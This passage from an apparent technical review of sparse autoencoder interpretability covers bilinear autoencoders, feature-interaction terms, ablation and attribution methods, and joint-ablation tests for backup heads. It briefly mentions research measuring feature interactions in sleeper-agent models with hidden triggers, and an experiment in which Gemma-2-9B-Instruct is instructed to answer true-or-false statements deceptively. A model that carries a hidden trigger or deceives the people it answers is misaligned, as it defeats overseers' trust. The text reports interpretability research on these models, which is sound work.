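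Dooms and Gauderis trained their autoencoders on one layer of Qwen3-0.6B, which took about ten minutes on a consumer graphics card. They looked for groups of features that work together, then plotted activations in the three dimensions that mattered most to each group. In one plot, the first digits of years formed a circle, and in another, uses of "new" formed a triangle. These were the most interesting of about 50 candidates. Most of the concepts looked linear, though roughly half of the plots showed some additional curved or clustered structure.

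Dooms and Gauderis's bilinear autoencoders did better than a TopK SAE on most layers, after correcting for the fact that an error in reconstructing x roughly doubles when converted into an error on the grid. But the bilinear autoencoders have no hard limit on the number of active features, only a penalty that makes each feature's strength uneven across inputs. When Dooms and Gauderis imposed a TopK limit, they needed more than 500 active features to match their other bilinear autoencoders, while the TopK SAE used 50.

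A follow-up paper, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026), compared three levels of feature complexity on Qwen3.5-0.8B. In the first, each feature is the square of a single projection. In the second, each feature is a weighted sum of a few such squares, drawn from a shared set. A sum of two squares is large when both directions are strongly present, and a difference can pick out one direction without the other. In the third, a feature can combine any number of products. Reconstruction improved at each level, but features at the third level spread over so many dimensions that they were hard to interpret, while most features at the second level could each be captured in about five dimensions.

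Dooms and colleagues also found that individual features were unstable. Features matched by 15% to 50% between autoencoders that differed only in the sparsity penalty, although the space the features covered together matched by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. They conclude that researchers should worry less about which decomposition is true and more about which is interpretable. The choice still matters for ablation, because deleting one feature has different effects in each decomposition.

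Neither bilinear paper tests whether its features affect the network's behaviour, and both leave this to future work. Such a test is harder than for an SAE because the reconstructed grid is usually not the grid of any activation, so it cannot be put straight back into the network. The reconstruction also does not record the activation's sign, because x and −x have the same grid.

### Separate codes for identity and integration

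A third proposal, *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026), makes a stronger claim about networks themselves, suggesting that activations contain two codes at once. The identity code records which concepts are present, and the integration code records how they combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy when combined with "birthday" but anxiety when combined with "diagnosis".

Claflin trained a TopK SAE with 50,000 features on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B and added a neural factorisation machine, a small network that predicts the SAE's reconstruction error from its features. One part of this network is linear. The other gives each feature a vector vᵢ of 300 numbers and computes, entry by entry,

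½[(Σ zᵢvᵢ)² − Σ(zᵢvᵢ)²]

The subtraction removes each feature's product with itself, leaving only products of different features. This avoids the bending of single features that complicates PolySAE.

Training everything together cut the reconstruction error by 41.3% compared with the SAE alone. It also cut a measure of how much the model's predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the activation by 51.6%. Hardly any of this improvement depends on the products. In a breakdown of the change in predictions, the linear part alone reduced it by 50.9%, the product part alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%, so adding the products to the linear part gained one percentage point. In an earlier version, in which Claflin trained the SAE first and the correction afterwards, the linear part made up 95.5% of the correction.

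Adding a linear function of the features to a linear decoder gives another linear decoder. The gains from this linear function can reflect better training or more flexible use of the features, but they can't be evidence of a separate code for interactions. Claflin accepts that a much larger SAE might learn some of these linear combinations.

Claflin's other structural evidence is that joint training split the features into two groups by the size of their SAE weights. Features with small weights contributed a larger share to the integration parts, with a correlation of −0.987 between size and share. Much of this could be arithmetic, because if a feature's direct weights are small, the remaining parts automatically make up more of its total.

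The behavioural test addresses interaction more directly. Claflin trained a second SAE on the output of the product part and chose the feature that differed most across texts that varied in formality (formal or informal) and emotion (emotional or neutral). Setting this feature to various values changed the scores of four matching sets of words, and the changes were not additive across the two properties (p = 0.027). Changing the linear part produced no such interaction. The design is sensible and goes further than the bilinear papers did, but the interaction effects were below 0.001 on the model's raw scores, and the main result concerns one feature out of 7,500. The integration features were also hard to interpret. The tokens that activated them most were typically "that" or a closing bracket.

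*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) takes the opposite approach and treats interactions as a defect to be reduced. The paper shows how a crosscoder could support a compact proof, which guarantees a model's performance with less work than checking every input. One error term in the proof measures how much the features interact, and the researchers use it as an extra penalty in training. Grouping features by this measure gave meaningful clusters. Interaction was also substantial in sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave differently when a hidden trigger appears.

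### Interaction term or composed feature

The strongest reason to prefer an interaction term is that it can show whether the network adds anything for a combination of concepts, which a composed feature does not. In the coloured shapes example, sparsity can produce a "blue square" feature whether or not the network adds anything for blue squares. A well-trained pair vector would be near zero if the network adds nothing, and would otherwise point in the direction of γ. Subtracting only the pair term would then remove the combination and leave "blue" and "square" in place.

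Interaction terms also scale better, because the dictionary needs features only for the separate concepts. The shared coordinates provide a pair vector even for an unfamiliar combination, such as the red circle that the composed dictionary failed to represent. They also preserve the link between related combinations, much as tensor-product binding does for "chef as subject" and "chef as object".

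The main example in Koromilas and colleagues' paper, Starbucks, can be used to argue for composed features. A product of "star" and "coffee" can't separate the company from text that merely mentions stars and coffee any better than a sum can. Whenever the two features are active on the same token with the same strengths, the decoder adds the same pair vector, whether the text is about the company or about astronomers drinking coffee. Only the encoder can tell the cases apart, and a "Starbucks" feature that is active only when the text is about the company does this. The network may also have learned the company as a single item, in which case "star times coffee" describes the company's name better than it describes the network's representation.

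Composed features are also easier to inspect. With 64 active features, an ordinary SAE describes an activation with 64 terms. A PolySAE adds terms for 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples, built from a few shared vectors. In the discussion of *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, one contributor argued that splitting features too finely is better than splitting them too little, because researchers can still trace circuits through the pieces, but acknowledged that splitting every combination would take exponentially many features.

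Which description works better probably depends on the combination. Word endings, grammatical roles, and colours and shapes combine in regular ways that shared coordinates could capture, while names and idioms have meanings that can't be predicted from their parts. Adding products to the decoder does not determine which description a dictionary learns, however. PolySAE still limits the number of active features, and one "blue square" feature uses less of that limit than separate "blue" and "square" features. When the activations are additive, the products do not improve reconstruction, so they do not offset this advantage.

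An ablation could show whether the network uses the pair vectors. The test would subtract only the pair term for "star" and "coffee" on tokens such as "Starbucks", then check whether the model loses facts about the company while still handling stars and coffee normally. If nothing changes, the term helps to describe the activation but has no role in that behaviour. Koromilas and colleagues' steering test can't distinguish these outcomes because it adds only dᵢ + dⱼ.

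## How a feature is ablated, and how the feature is chosen

To test whether a network uses a feature, researchers change the feature's strength while the network runs and measure the effect on the output. The result depends on the new strength, the token positions where they change it, and whether they keep the reconstruction error. It also depends on how they chose the feature. Many researchers pick features whose strength correlates with a behaviour, but these features may have little effect on it.

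### One ablation, step by step

Ablating feature i at one layer of a language model takes five steps:

1. Run the model up to that layer to get the activation x.
2. Encode x to get the strengths z, decode them to get the reconstruction x̂, and store the error e = x − x̂.
3. Replace the strength zᵢ with a new value r and leave the other strengths alone.
4. Decode the changed strengths and add e back.
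5. Put the result in place of x, run the remaining layers, and compare the output with that of a normal run.

Because the decoder is linear, the new activation is

x + (r − zᵢ)dᵢ

which is x − zᵢdᵢ when r is zero.

Some researchers don't add the error back. The ablated run then lacks both the feature and the error, so a change in the output could come from either. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, found that their SAEs for the small language model Pythia-70M left 1–15% of the variance unexplained, and that removing the errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. One can still isolate a feature's effect without the error by comparing a reconstruction that includes the feature with one that doesn't, but both runs then use a model that the reconstruction has already altered. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode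 Both Concepts and Functions*, kept the error when they measured accuracy on tasks and compared reconstructions when they studied how single features change the output.

### Choosing the new strength

Zero ablation sets r to 0, mean ablation sets it to the feature's average strength over a dataset, and resample ablation sets it to the feature's strength on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because zero has no special meaning for most parts of a network. Zero does have a special meaning for an SAE feature, however, because the feature is inactive on most tokens.

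The effect of mean ablation depends on the dataset used to compute the mean. Suppose a feature has strength 10 on 1% of the tokens in ordinary text and is otherwise inactive. Its mean is 0.1, so mean ablation is almost the same as zero ablation. But if the mean is computed only on prompts for one task, and the feature has strength 10 on all of them, mean ablation changes nothing, even if the task depends on the feature. Marks and colleagues average over the task's own prompts, separately for each position, so their ablations remove only what differs between prompts.

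Resample ablation lets a researcher choose which difference to test by choosing the prompt that supplies the replacement activations. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in". Replacing some of its activations with those from "The Louvre is in" tests the effect of changing the landmark, since both prompts are English statements about a location. Using activations from an Italian translation of the original prompt would test the effect of changing the language instead.

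Any replacement can do damage beyond removing information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, which removes information about the input, from spoofing, which inserts false information or creates a combination the model has never encountered. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage. They tested this on attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) argues for resampling on the grounds that zeros and means push activations too far from their usual values, but in this test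 resampling generally did more damage than the mean. Zero ablation is probably less disruptive for SAE features than for these components, because SAE features are usually at zero.

Clamping sets a feature to a fixed value, often a negative one, whenever it is active. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this on a feature for natural selection and adaptation, whose strength reached 10.88 in their biology questions. They gave Gemma-2B a multiple-choice question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the feature set to zero, the model still chose the right answer with a probability above 0.99. With the feature clamped to about −20, it chose a wrong answer with equally high probability.

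This is a much larger intervention than an ablation. If the feature's original strength is 5, clamping it to −20 subtracts 25dᵢ from the activation, five times as much as zero ablation does. The feature also could not normally have a strength of −20, because an SAE encoder with a ReLU never produces negative strengths. To check whether the feature's direction mattered, Farrell and colleagues used the original features to decide when to intervene but clamped randomly chosen ones. This worked much less well on Gemma-2-2B, but on Gemma-2B it removed knowledge just as effectively. Clamping can therefore change an answer without showing that the model relied on the feature's direction.

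### Choosing the positions

A feature for Turkey may be active at the word "Turkey" and inactive at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Ablating it only at the final position then has no effect, even though attention heads may have copied information there from "Turkey". Ablating it at "Turkey" may also fail if attention heads have already copied the information, as happens with information about a word's first letter in the later layers of Gemma-2-2B.

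Researchers can ablate a feature at every position without knowing where the model uses it, but this removes the feature from every role it plays in the prompt. Ablating only at the final position is a narrower test, which Hoang and colleagues used to measure accuracy. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) ablated features at every position except the first.

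### Removing "blue" or "blue square"

In the example of the four coloured shapes, one dictionary has a feature for each colour and each shape, and the other has a feature for each object. The table gives each activation's coordinates along blue, red, square and circle, in that order.

| Object | Before ablation | "Blue" set to 0 | "Blue square" set to 0 | "Blue square" set to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
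| blue square | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0.25, 0) |
| blue circle | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1.25, 0, 0.25, 1) |
| red square | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0.25, 1, 1.25, 0) |
| red circle | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0.25, 1, 0.25, 1) |

Suppose later layers treat an object as blue if its blue coordinate is above 0.5, and as a square if its square coordinate is above 0.5. Setting the "blue" feature to zero then removes only the colour. Setting the "blue square" feature to zero removes both the colour and the shape of the blue square, but the blue circle stays blue. Ablating "blue circle" as well would remove blue everywhere, but the objects that were blue would also lose their shapes. As with absorbed first letters, removing only blue means subtracting just the blue component of each decoder direction,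 which requires already knowing the blue direction.

The model needs the "blue square" feature to recognise blue in squares but not in circles, so a researcher who tested only blue squares might wrongly conclude that the model always needs it to recognise blue.

In the last column, the four objects are equally common, so the feature's mean strength is 0.25. Mean ablation adds a little blue and a little square to the three objects that are not blue squares, while zero ablation leaves them unchanged.

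Ablating a composed feature can also introduce a concept that was absent from the input. In the toy model of *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, the two opposite directions on the horizontal axis can be called blue and red, and those on the vertical axis square and circle. An input with blue at strength 0.8 and square at 0.4 has the activation (0.8, 0.4). A dictionary whose features lie along the diagonals represents this activation as the sum of a "blue square" contribution, (0.6, 0.6), and a "blue circle" contribution, (0.2, −0.2). Ablating "blue square" leaves (0.2, −0.2), which represents a weak circle instead of a square.

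### Features that track a concept without driving behaviour

A feature changes the output only if later layers respond to its decoder direction. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured what activates a feature separately from what the feature does. They projected each feature's decoder direction straight onto the model's vocabulary and listed the 20 tokens it favoured most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. To get the output score, they strengthened the feature on a neutral prompt and measured how much this promoted a token from the list.

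In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores occurred mainly in the first half of the layers, and high output scores in the last third. One early feature, which responded to the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Amplifying it moderately did little, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A late feature had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write about hair. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both. They may still affect the output, because the output score measures only a feature's effect on its own list of words.

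### What observation cannot determine

Guo and colleagues prove a more general limit on choosing features by observation. In this approach, a researcher runs the model on many prompts, records the activations and outputs, and looks for features related to the behaviour.

Suppose two features have equal strengths on every recorded prompt, and the output always equals that strength. The network might be using only the first feature, only the second, or the average of the two. The records are the same in all three cases, so no correlation, probe or significance test computed from them can tell the cases apart. But ablating the first feature would remove the whole output in the first case, none of it in the second and half of it in the third.

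The proof covers any intervention whose average change to the activations lies outside the directions in which the recorded activations vary. Without further assumptions about the network, the records are then compatible with an effect of any size, positive or negative. Guo and colleagues' test groups each contained at most eleven prompts, far fewer than the number of activation dimensions, and almost all of the change made by steering lay outside the observed variation. More prompts would cover more directions, but a researcher with access to the model can get the missing information directly by calculating gradients.

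A gradient g lists how fast the output changes as each coordinate of the activation changes. Multiplying it by the intended change predicts the effect to first order. For an ablation at one position, the prediction is

(r − zᵢ)(dᵢ · g)

Guo and colleagues call this prediction, averaged over prompts, the intervention attribution. When the intervention affects several positions, the total prediction is the sum of the predictions for each position. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every feature. Marks and colleagues chose features for their circuits using such predictions, along with a more accurate version that averages the gradient over values between the original and the replacement.

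The difference between this attribution and the change that a linear probe implies splits exactly into three terms:

- The response may be curved. Suppose the output rises by 1 as a feature's strength goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Comparing prompts with strengths 0 and 4 gives a slope of 0.25, but the slope at strength 4 is zero.
- Something else may vary along with the feature. A probe attributes the whole change to the feature, while an ablation leaves the other factor in place. The other factor may be another feature or the same feature at another position.
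- The size of the edit and the model's sensitivity to it may be related. Suppose a feature has strength 2 on half the prompts, where its direction raises the output at a rate of 1, and strength 0 on the rest, where its direction lowers the output at a rate of 1. The average sensitivity is zero, but ablation lowers the output by 2 on half the prompts. This term vanishes for steering, because steering makes the same edit on every prompt.

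One of Guo and colleagues' examples uses the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. An observational method selected 39 features for the task. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much. The lower-ranked feature had therefore been reducing the probability of the right answer. Gradients predicted both changes closely. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards, under a rule that required a task where attribution had done better, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

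The broader evidence comes from ablating single features in four models, on up to nine tasks per model, including factual recall and arithmetic. The table shows how often each method predicted the right sign of a non-zero effect, and its average error in standard deviations of the answer's log probability.

| Model | Gradient, right sign | Probe, right sign | Gradient, error | Probe, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
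| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probes used only the final position, so they predicted no change for any feature that was inactive there. The researchers counted these predictions as wrong, so the probes' 17–35% does not mean that they usually predicted the opposite sign. Probes that averaged over positions rarely predicted no change, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16–54% of cases.

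Guo and colleagues selected up to ten features per task by several methods and ablated each set on new prompts. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe weights. Attribution's advantage over the observational method from the "Turkish" example was less certain, and that method did better on Gemma-2-2B. A larger effect on the answer is also not necessarily more precise.

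Gradients can also miss the effect of ablating a feature. In the flat-response example, the gradient at strength 4 is zero, yet setting the feature to zero lowers the output by 1. In steering tests, attribution identified the most influential feature in all 28 combinations when the change was one standard deviation, in 16 when it was as large as the feature's maximum strength, and in 5 when it was five times that maximum. Choosing at random would be right in about 3 on average.

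Thresholds in later dictionaries also make it harder to trace effects from one SAE to another. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that zeroing one feature changed which later features were active in 74–89% of cases across five public pairs of TopK SAEs. Most of the resulting change in feature strengths came from features that switched on or off. A method that assumes the same later features stay active would miss this part of the effect.

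### Probe weights and gradients on a true-or-false task

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared ways of selecting features for one behaviour in detail. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to respond deceptively to factual statements with "True" or "False". A linear probe could predict from the model's activations whether a statement was true. They ranked the SAE's 16,384 features once by how closely their decoder directions matched the probe, and once by the size of the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to each feature. The two top-100 lists had only 12 features in common.

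They then ablated sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer changed.

| Features ablated | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by probe match and activity | 17.6% | 40% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Closest match to the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0% |

Ablating the features that matched the probe most closely changed the probe's score more than ablating the features high in both rankings, but it changed half as many answers. Removing the probe's direction entirely did affect the model's output, changing 18.1% of answers. The best set of features also came from the probe, using a method that considered both each feature's direction and how strongly it was active. So the mistake was to choose features by direction alone.

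Gradients alone did poorly here, which seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' results. They probably did poorly because Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by the gradient's average size, without multiplying it by the feature's strength. A feature that is never active can have a large gradient, but ablating it does nothing. Ranking by size also mixes features that favour "True" with features that favour "False", and their effects can cancel. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) multiplied gradients by feature strengths and obtained much larger steering effects than with correlations, though the chosen features were slightly less selective.

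A feature's activity matters more for zero ablation than for steering, because zero ablation can only remove the feature's existing contribution, while steering can add the feature's direction even when it is inactive. This may be why *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found similarity to a probe's direction useful for choosing features to steer, while Tiwari and colleagues found it a poor guide for choosing features to ablate.

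The changed answers also don't identify a deception mechanism. In one test on 800 statements, ablating 16 features from both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The ablation made the model more likely to say "False" without making it more honest. The experiment covers one layer of one model.

### Choosing features by the damage they do

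A researcher could skip prediction, ablate every feature in turn, and keep those whose ablation does the most damage. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that this can select artefacts of the dictionary. They trained TopK SAEs several times on the same activations, changing only the random seed. In five models, about 44 to 48 of the 50 features selected this way had no close match in another training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

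The cause is a few extremely large values in the activations, which put most of the variance along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct that direction from several features that only partly align with it, as long as their other components cancel. For example, contributions of (1, 1) and (1, −1) add up to (2, 0). Ablating the first leaves (1, −1), whose second coordinate is −1 instead of the original 0. In four models, removing only the components outside the main direction did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole feature, so most of the damage came from breaking the cancellation.

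Adding an L1 penalty in GPT-2 raised the share of top features with a match in another run from 6.4% to 94.9%. Training the SAE without the dominant direction and adding it back afterwards also raised this share. The low match rate did not occur in the two Gemma-2 models, where that direction was less dominant. Training a second dictionary helps check whether a damaging feature reflects the network or just one way of dividing up its activations.

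### Ablating features for in-context learning

Hoang and colleagues tested features on four tasks in which Gemma-2-2B has to use information from its prompt. The first was to copy the word that followed a random sequence when it appeared earlier. The second was to output the label that the prompt assigned to certain words. The third was to apply rules about made-up categories, and the fourth was to translate from examples.

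They chose features by observation alone, keeping those active at the final position on at least 90% of examples and across nearly all variations of the prompt. They ablated all the chosen features for a task together at that position and kept the error. As controls, they ran 20 ablations, each on the same number of other features with similar frequency and average strength. The table gives the number of features and the accuracy after ablation, with the controls' average in brackets. Accuracy before ablation was 100% because the tests used only examples that the unmodified model got right.

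| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 features: 95.7% (98.3%) | 5 features: 65.1% (95.7%) | 4 features: 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Word labels | 25 features: 76.5% (93.4%) | 9 features: 18.4% (93.6%) | 14 features: 19.9% (94.7%) |
| Made-up rules | 78 features: 71.3% (94.4%) | 22 features: 47.1% (95.7%) | 20 features: 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translation | 27 features: 89.9% (98.7%) | 14 features: 72.9% (98.2%) | 16 features: 66.0% (97.5%) |

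Ablating nine TopK features cut accuracy on word labels from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating matched controls left it at 93.6%. Ablating five ReLU features barely affected copying. Selecting features by observation can therefore find ones that affect behaviour, but doesn't guarantee it. Ablating ReLU features had weaker effects than ablating TopK features on all four tasks, despite removing at least as many. The ReLU SAE may spread the relevant information over features that the selection missed, or leave more of it in the reconstruction error, but the experiment can't tell which.

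The drop to 18.4% shows that the nine features together were necessary for most of the tested examples, at that position and with zero as the replacement. The controls make it unlikely that removing any nine similarly active features would have the same effect. But the result does not show that each of the nine is necessary, that together they are enough to do the task, or that they serve only this task. The reported overlap between the TopK sets implies that four of the nine were also among the five features for copying.

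It also does not show that a feature has the same effect each time. Hoang and colleagues removed individual features in many contexts and compared the changes in the model's scores for every next token. Of the 239 feature selections across the four tasks and three SAEs, only three changed the scores in a consistent direction. Varying effects make sense for a feature involved in copying, because the word to be copied changes from prompt to prompt.

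An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda compare two simple circuits. If the output requires both A and B, ablating either one breaks it. If either A or B is enough, ablating only one has no effect, even though both may perform the same function. In a run on a corrupted prompt, restoring just one of them recovers the behaviour in the second circuit but not in the first.

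## When the effects of ablating two features do not add up

Ablating two features together helps distinguish an irrelevant feature from one whose loss another feature can compensate for. The joint-ablation test runs the network four times: with features A and B intact, without A, without B, and without either. It then compares the drop in the behaviour from removing both with the sum of the drops from removing each alone.

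Let y₁₁ be the behaviour with both features, y₀₁ without A, y₁₀ without B, and y₀₀ without either. The separate drops are y₁₁ − y₀₁ and y₁₁ − y₁₀, and the joint drop is y₁₁ − y₀₀, so

joint drop − sum of separate drops = −(y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀) = −γ

The test therefore measures the interaction γ with its sign reversed. The table gives the result for four simple behaviours. In the first, A and B each contribute a half, and the other three are each either 0 or 1.

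| Behaviour | Drop without A | Drop without B | Sum | Joint drop | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A AND B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A OR B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A XOR B | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

When two active features combine by AND, ablating either one stops the behaviour, so adding the separate drops counts the same loss twice. When they combine by OR, ablating only one leaves the behaviour intact, so the separate drops sum to zero even though ablating both stops it. When they combine by XOR, the behaviour is off while both are active, and ablating only one switches it on.

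Heimersheim and Nanda give a made-up example of an AND. To complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds only when it receives both words. They note that the AND pattern can also come from a chain in which a later component depends on an earlier one, because ablating either one breaks the chain. The OR pattern can come from two components working in parallel.

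### What one-at-a-time searches miss

Many methods for finding the parts of a network behind a behaviour ablate candidates one by one. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, show that these searches find all the components when the behaviour needs every one of them (an AND), but only some when any one is enough (an OR). Suppose either A or B is enough. If the search ablates A first, the behaviour doesn't change, so the search leaves A out from then on. The behaviour now depends on B, so the search keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A instead. Methods that rank components by gradients can miss both.

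The reverse search starts with every component at a replacement value and restores them one at a time. It finds every part of an OR but can miss parts of an AND. Chen and colleagues run both searches and classify connections found only by ablation as AND, those found only by restoration as OR, and those found by both as additive. The two searches must be equally strict, or some additive connections end up in the wrong group. In their experiments, OR typically linked backup paths for one function, while AND often joined paths with different functions that were all necessary.

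*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect of patching a set of components equals the sum of their separate effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more. The number of interaction terms grows quickly, reaching 65,519 for sixteen components. Patching more components can even do less damage. The researchers tested GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, where the model should complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They replaced attention heads' outputs with outputs from a prompt with different names. Doing this to all 144 heads reduced the model's preference for the right name less than doing it to only the 26 heads in the known circuit for this task.

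They also show that an interaction depends on how far the two changes move the activation and how curved the network's response is between the four runs. Applied to two SAE features at the same layer and position, their argument gives

γ = zᵢzⱼ (dᵢ · H̄dⱼ)

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the behaviour, averaged over the activations between the four runs. For an affine computation, H̄ is zero. Removing only half of each feature's contribution cuts γ to about a quarter but only roughly halves the separate effects, so additivity is a better approximation for gentle edits.

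### Sixteen features at once

Testing every combination of 16 features would take 65,536 runs per prompt, so Ma and colleagues sampled combinations. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and token position and kept each one with probability one half, removing the contributions of the rest. They measured the behaviour for 384 random subsets, fitted models to 256 of them, and tested the models on the other 128.

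The first-order model has a constant and one coefficient per feature, 17 numbers in all. The pairwise model adds a coefficient for each of the 120 pairs. The SAE Additivity Residual, SAR₁, is the share of the behaviour's variance across subsets that the best first-order model leaves unexplained. SAR₂ is the same quantity for the pairwise model. If SAR₁ is 0.05, the features' individual effects explain 95% of the variance.

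Ma and colleagues prove that if each feature is kept independently with probability p,

SAR₁ = Σ [p(1 − p)]ᵏ Δ_B² / V

The sum runs over every group B of two or more features, k is the number of features in the group, and V is the variance of the behaviour. Δ_B is the group's interaction, averaged over the possible choices of which other features to keep. With two features and p = ½, the formula reduces to γ²/(16V). The table lists y with both features, only A, only B, and neither, where a and b are 1 if the corresponding feature is kept and 0 otherwise.

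| Behaviour | Values of y | V | γ²/16 | SAR₁ | Best first-order model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3/16 | 1/16 | 1/3 | −¼ + ½a + ½b |
| OR | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3/16 | 1/16 | 1/3 | ¼ + ½a + ½b |
| XOR | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | ½ |

AND and OR get the same score because squaring γ removes its sign. Their first-order models also have the same coefficients, although ablating either feature alone stops the AND behaviour but not the OR behaviour. The pairwise model distinguishes them because its coefficient for the pair is 1 for AND and −1 for OR. Changing p would also distinguish them. At p = 0.75, SAR₁ is 1/7 for AND and 3/5 for OR.

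The main experiments covered six behaviours in three language models. The table gives the median SAR₁ over 1,000 prompts for each combination of behaviour and model, measured at fairly late layers.

| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| Choosing a gendered pronoun | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.082 |
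| Recalling a fact | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Indirect object identification | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.042 |
| Comparing numbers | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.056 |

Individual effects therefore explained about 92% to 98% of the variance. In most of the 18 combinations, interactions between pairs accounted for more than 60% of the remaining variance. Including these interactions also improved the ranking of unseen subsets in every combination, and raised the average rank correlation with measured behaviour from 0.978 to 0.996.

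Interactions were larger in earlier layers. For factual recall, SAR₁ was between 0.17 and 0.28 at the earliest layers tested and between 0.06 and 0.09 at the latest. Part of this fall is probably due to the smaller number of nonlinear layers remaining after a late layer, rather than to the dictionary. For copying in Llama, SAR₁ instead rose from 0.20 to 0.26.

Ma and colleagues tested whether SAE features are better units than arbitrary ones by mixing each set of 16 contributions into 16 other vectors with the same span and sum. The SAE features had a lower SAR₁ in all 18 comparisons. The gap was large for subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B (0.022 against 0.120) and negligible for number comparison in the same model (0.065 against 0.066).

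SAR₁ can be low even when one feature is a perfect backup for another. Suppose 14 of the 16 features each add 1 to the behaviour, and the other two form an OR that adds 1 if either is active. The additive features contribute 14/4 to the variance and the OR contributes 3/16, of which 1/16 is interaction. SAR₁ is then only 0.017, at the low end of the measured range, yet ablating either OR feature alone does nothing. The test covers only features that are already highly active at one layer, so it leaves out any backup that becomes active later in the network. It also involves only ablation. When Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 steering directions instead, SAR₁ was 0.64.

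### Backups that matter only after an ablation

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding such backups and tests it on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Earlier research on this task had identified three main heads, which write the correct name to the output, and eight backup heads. These are attention heads, not SAE features, but the joint-ablation test works the same way. The measure of behaviour is the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name, which is 2.57 in the intact model.

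| Heads ablated | Sum of separate drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all 11 heads did almost twice as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, while the effects of ablating a random set of the same size were roughly additive. The extra damage comes from the interaction between the two groups, since within each group the joint drop was slightly smaller than the sum of the separate drops. Treating each group as one unit gives γ = 0.28 + 0.30 − 1.30 = −0.72. The negative sign matches an OR, but only a partial one, because ablating either group alone does some damage and ablating both leaves about half of the original preference.

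Ablating the main heads raised the backups' direct contribution to the preference from 0.57 to 1.68. This increase explains how so little of the behaviour was lost, but not why the network has backups.

Gong and colleagues prove that a perfect backup can be impossible to detect in the intact network. Let q be 1 while the main heads are working and 0 when they are removed, let b be 1 while the backup is present, and suppose the behaviour is

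q + (1 − q)b

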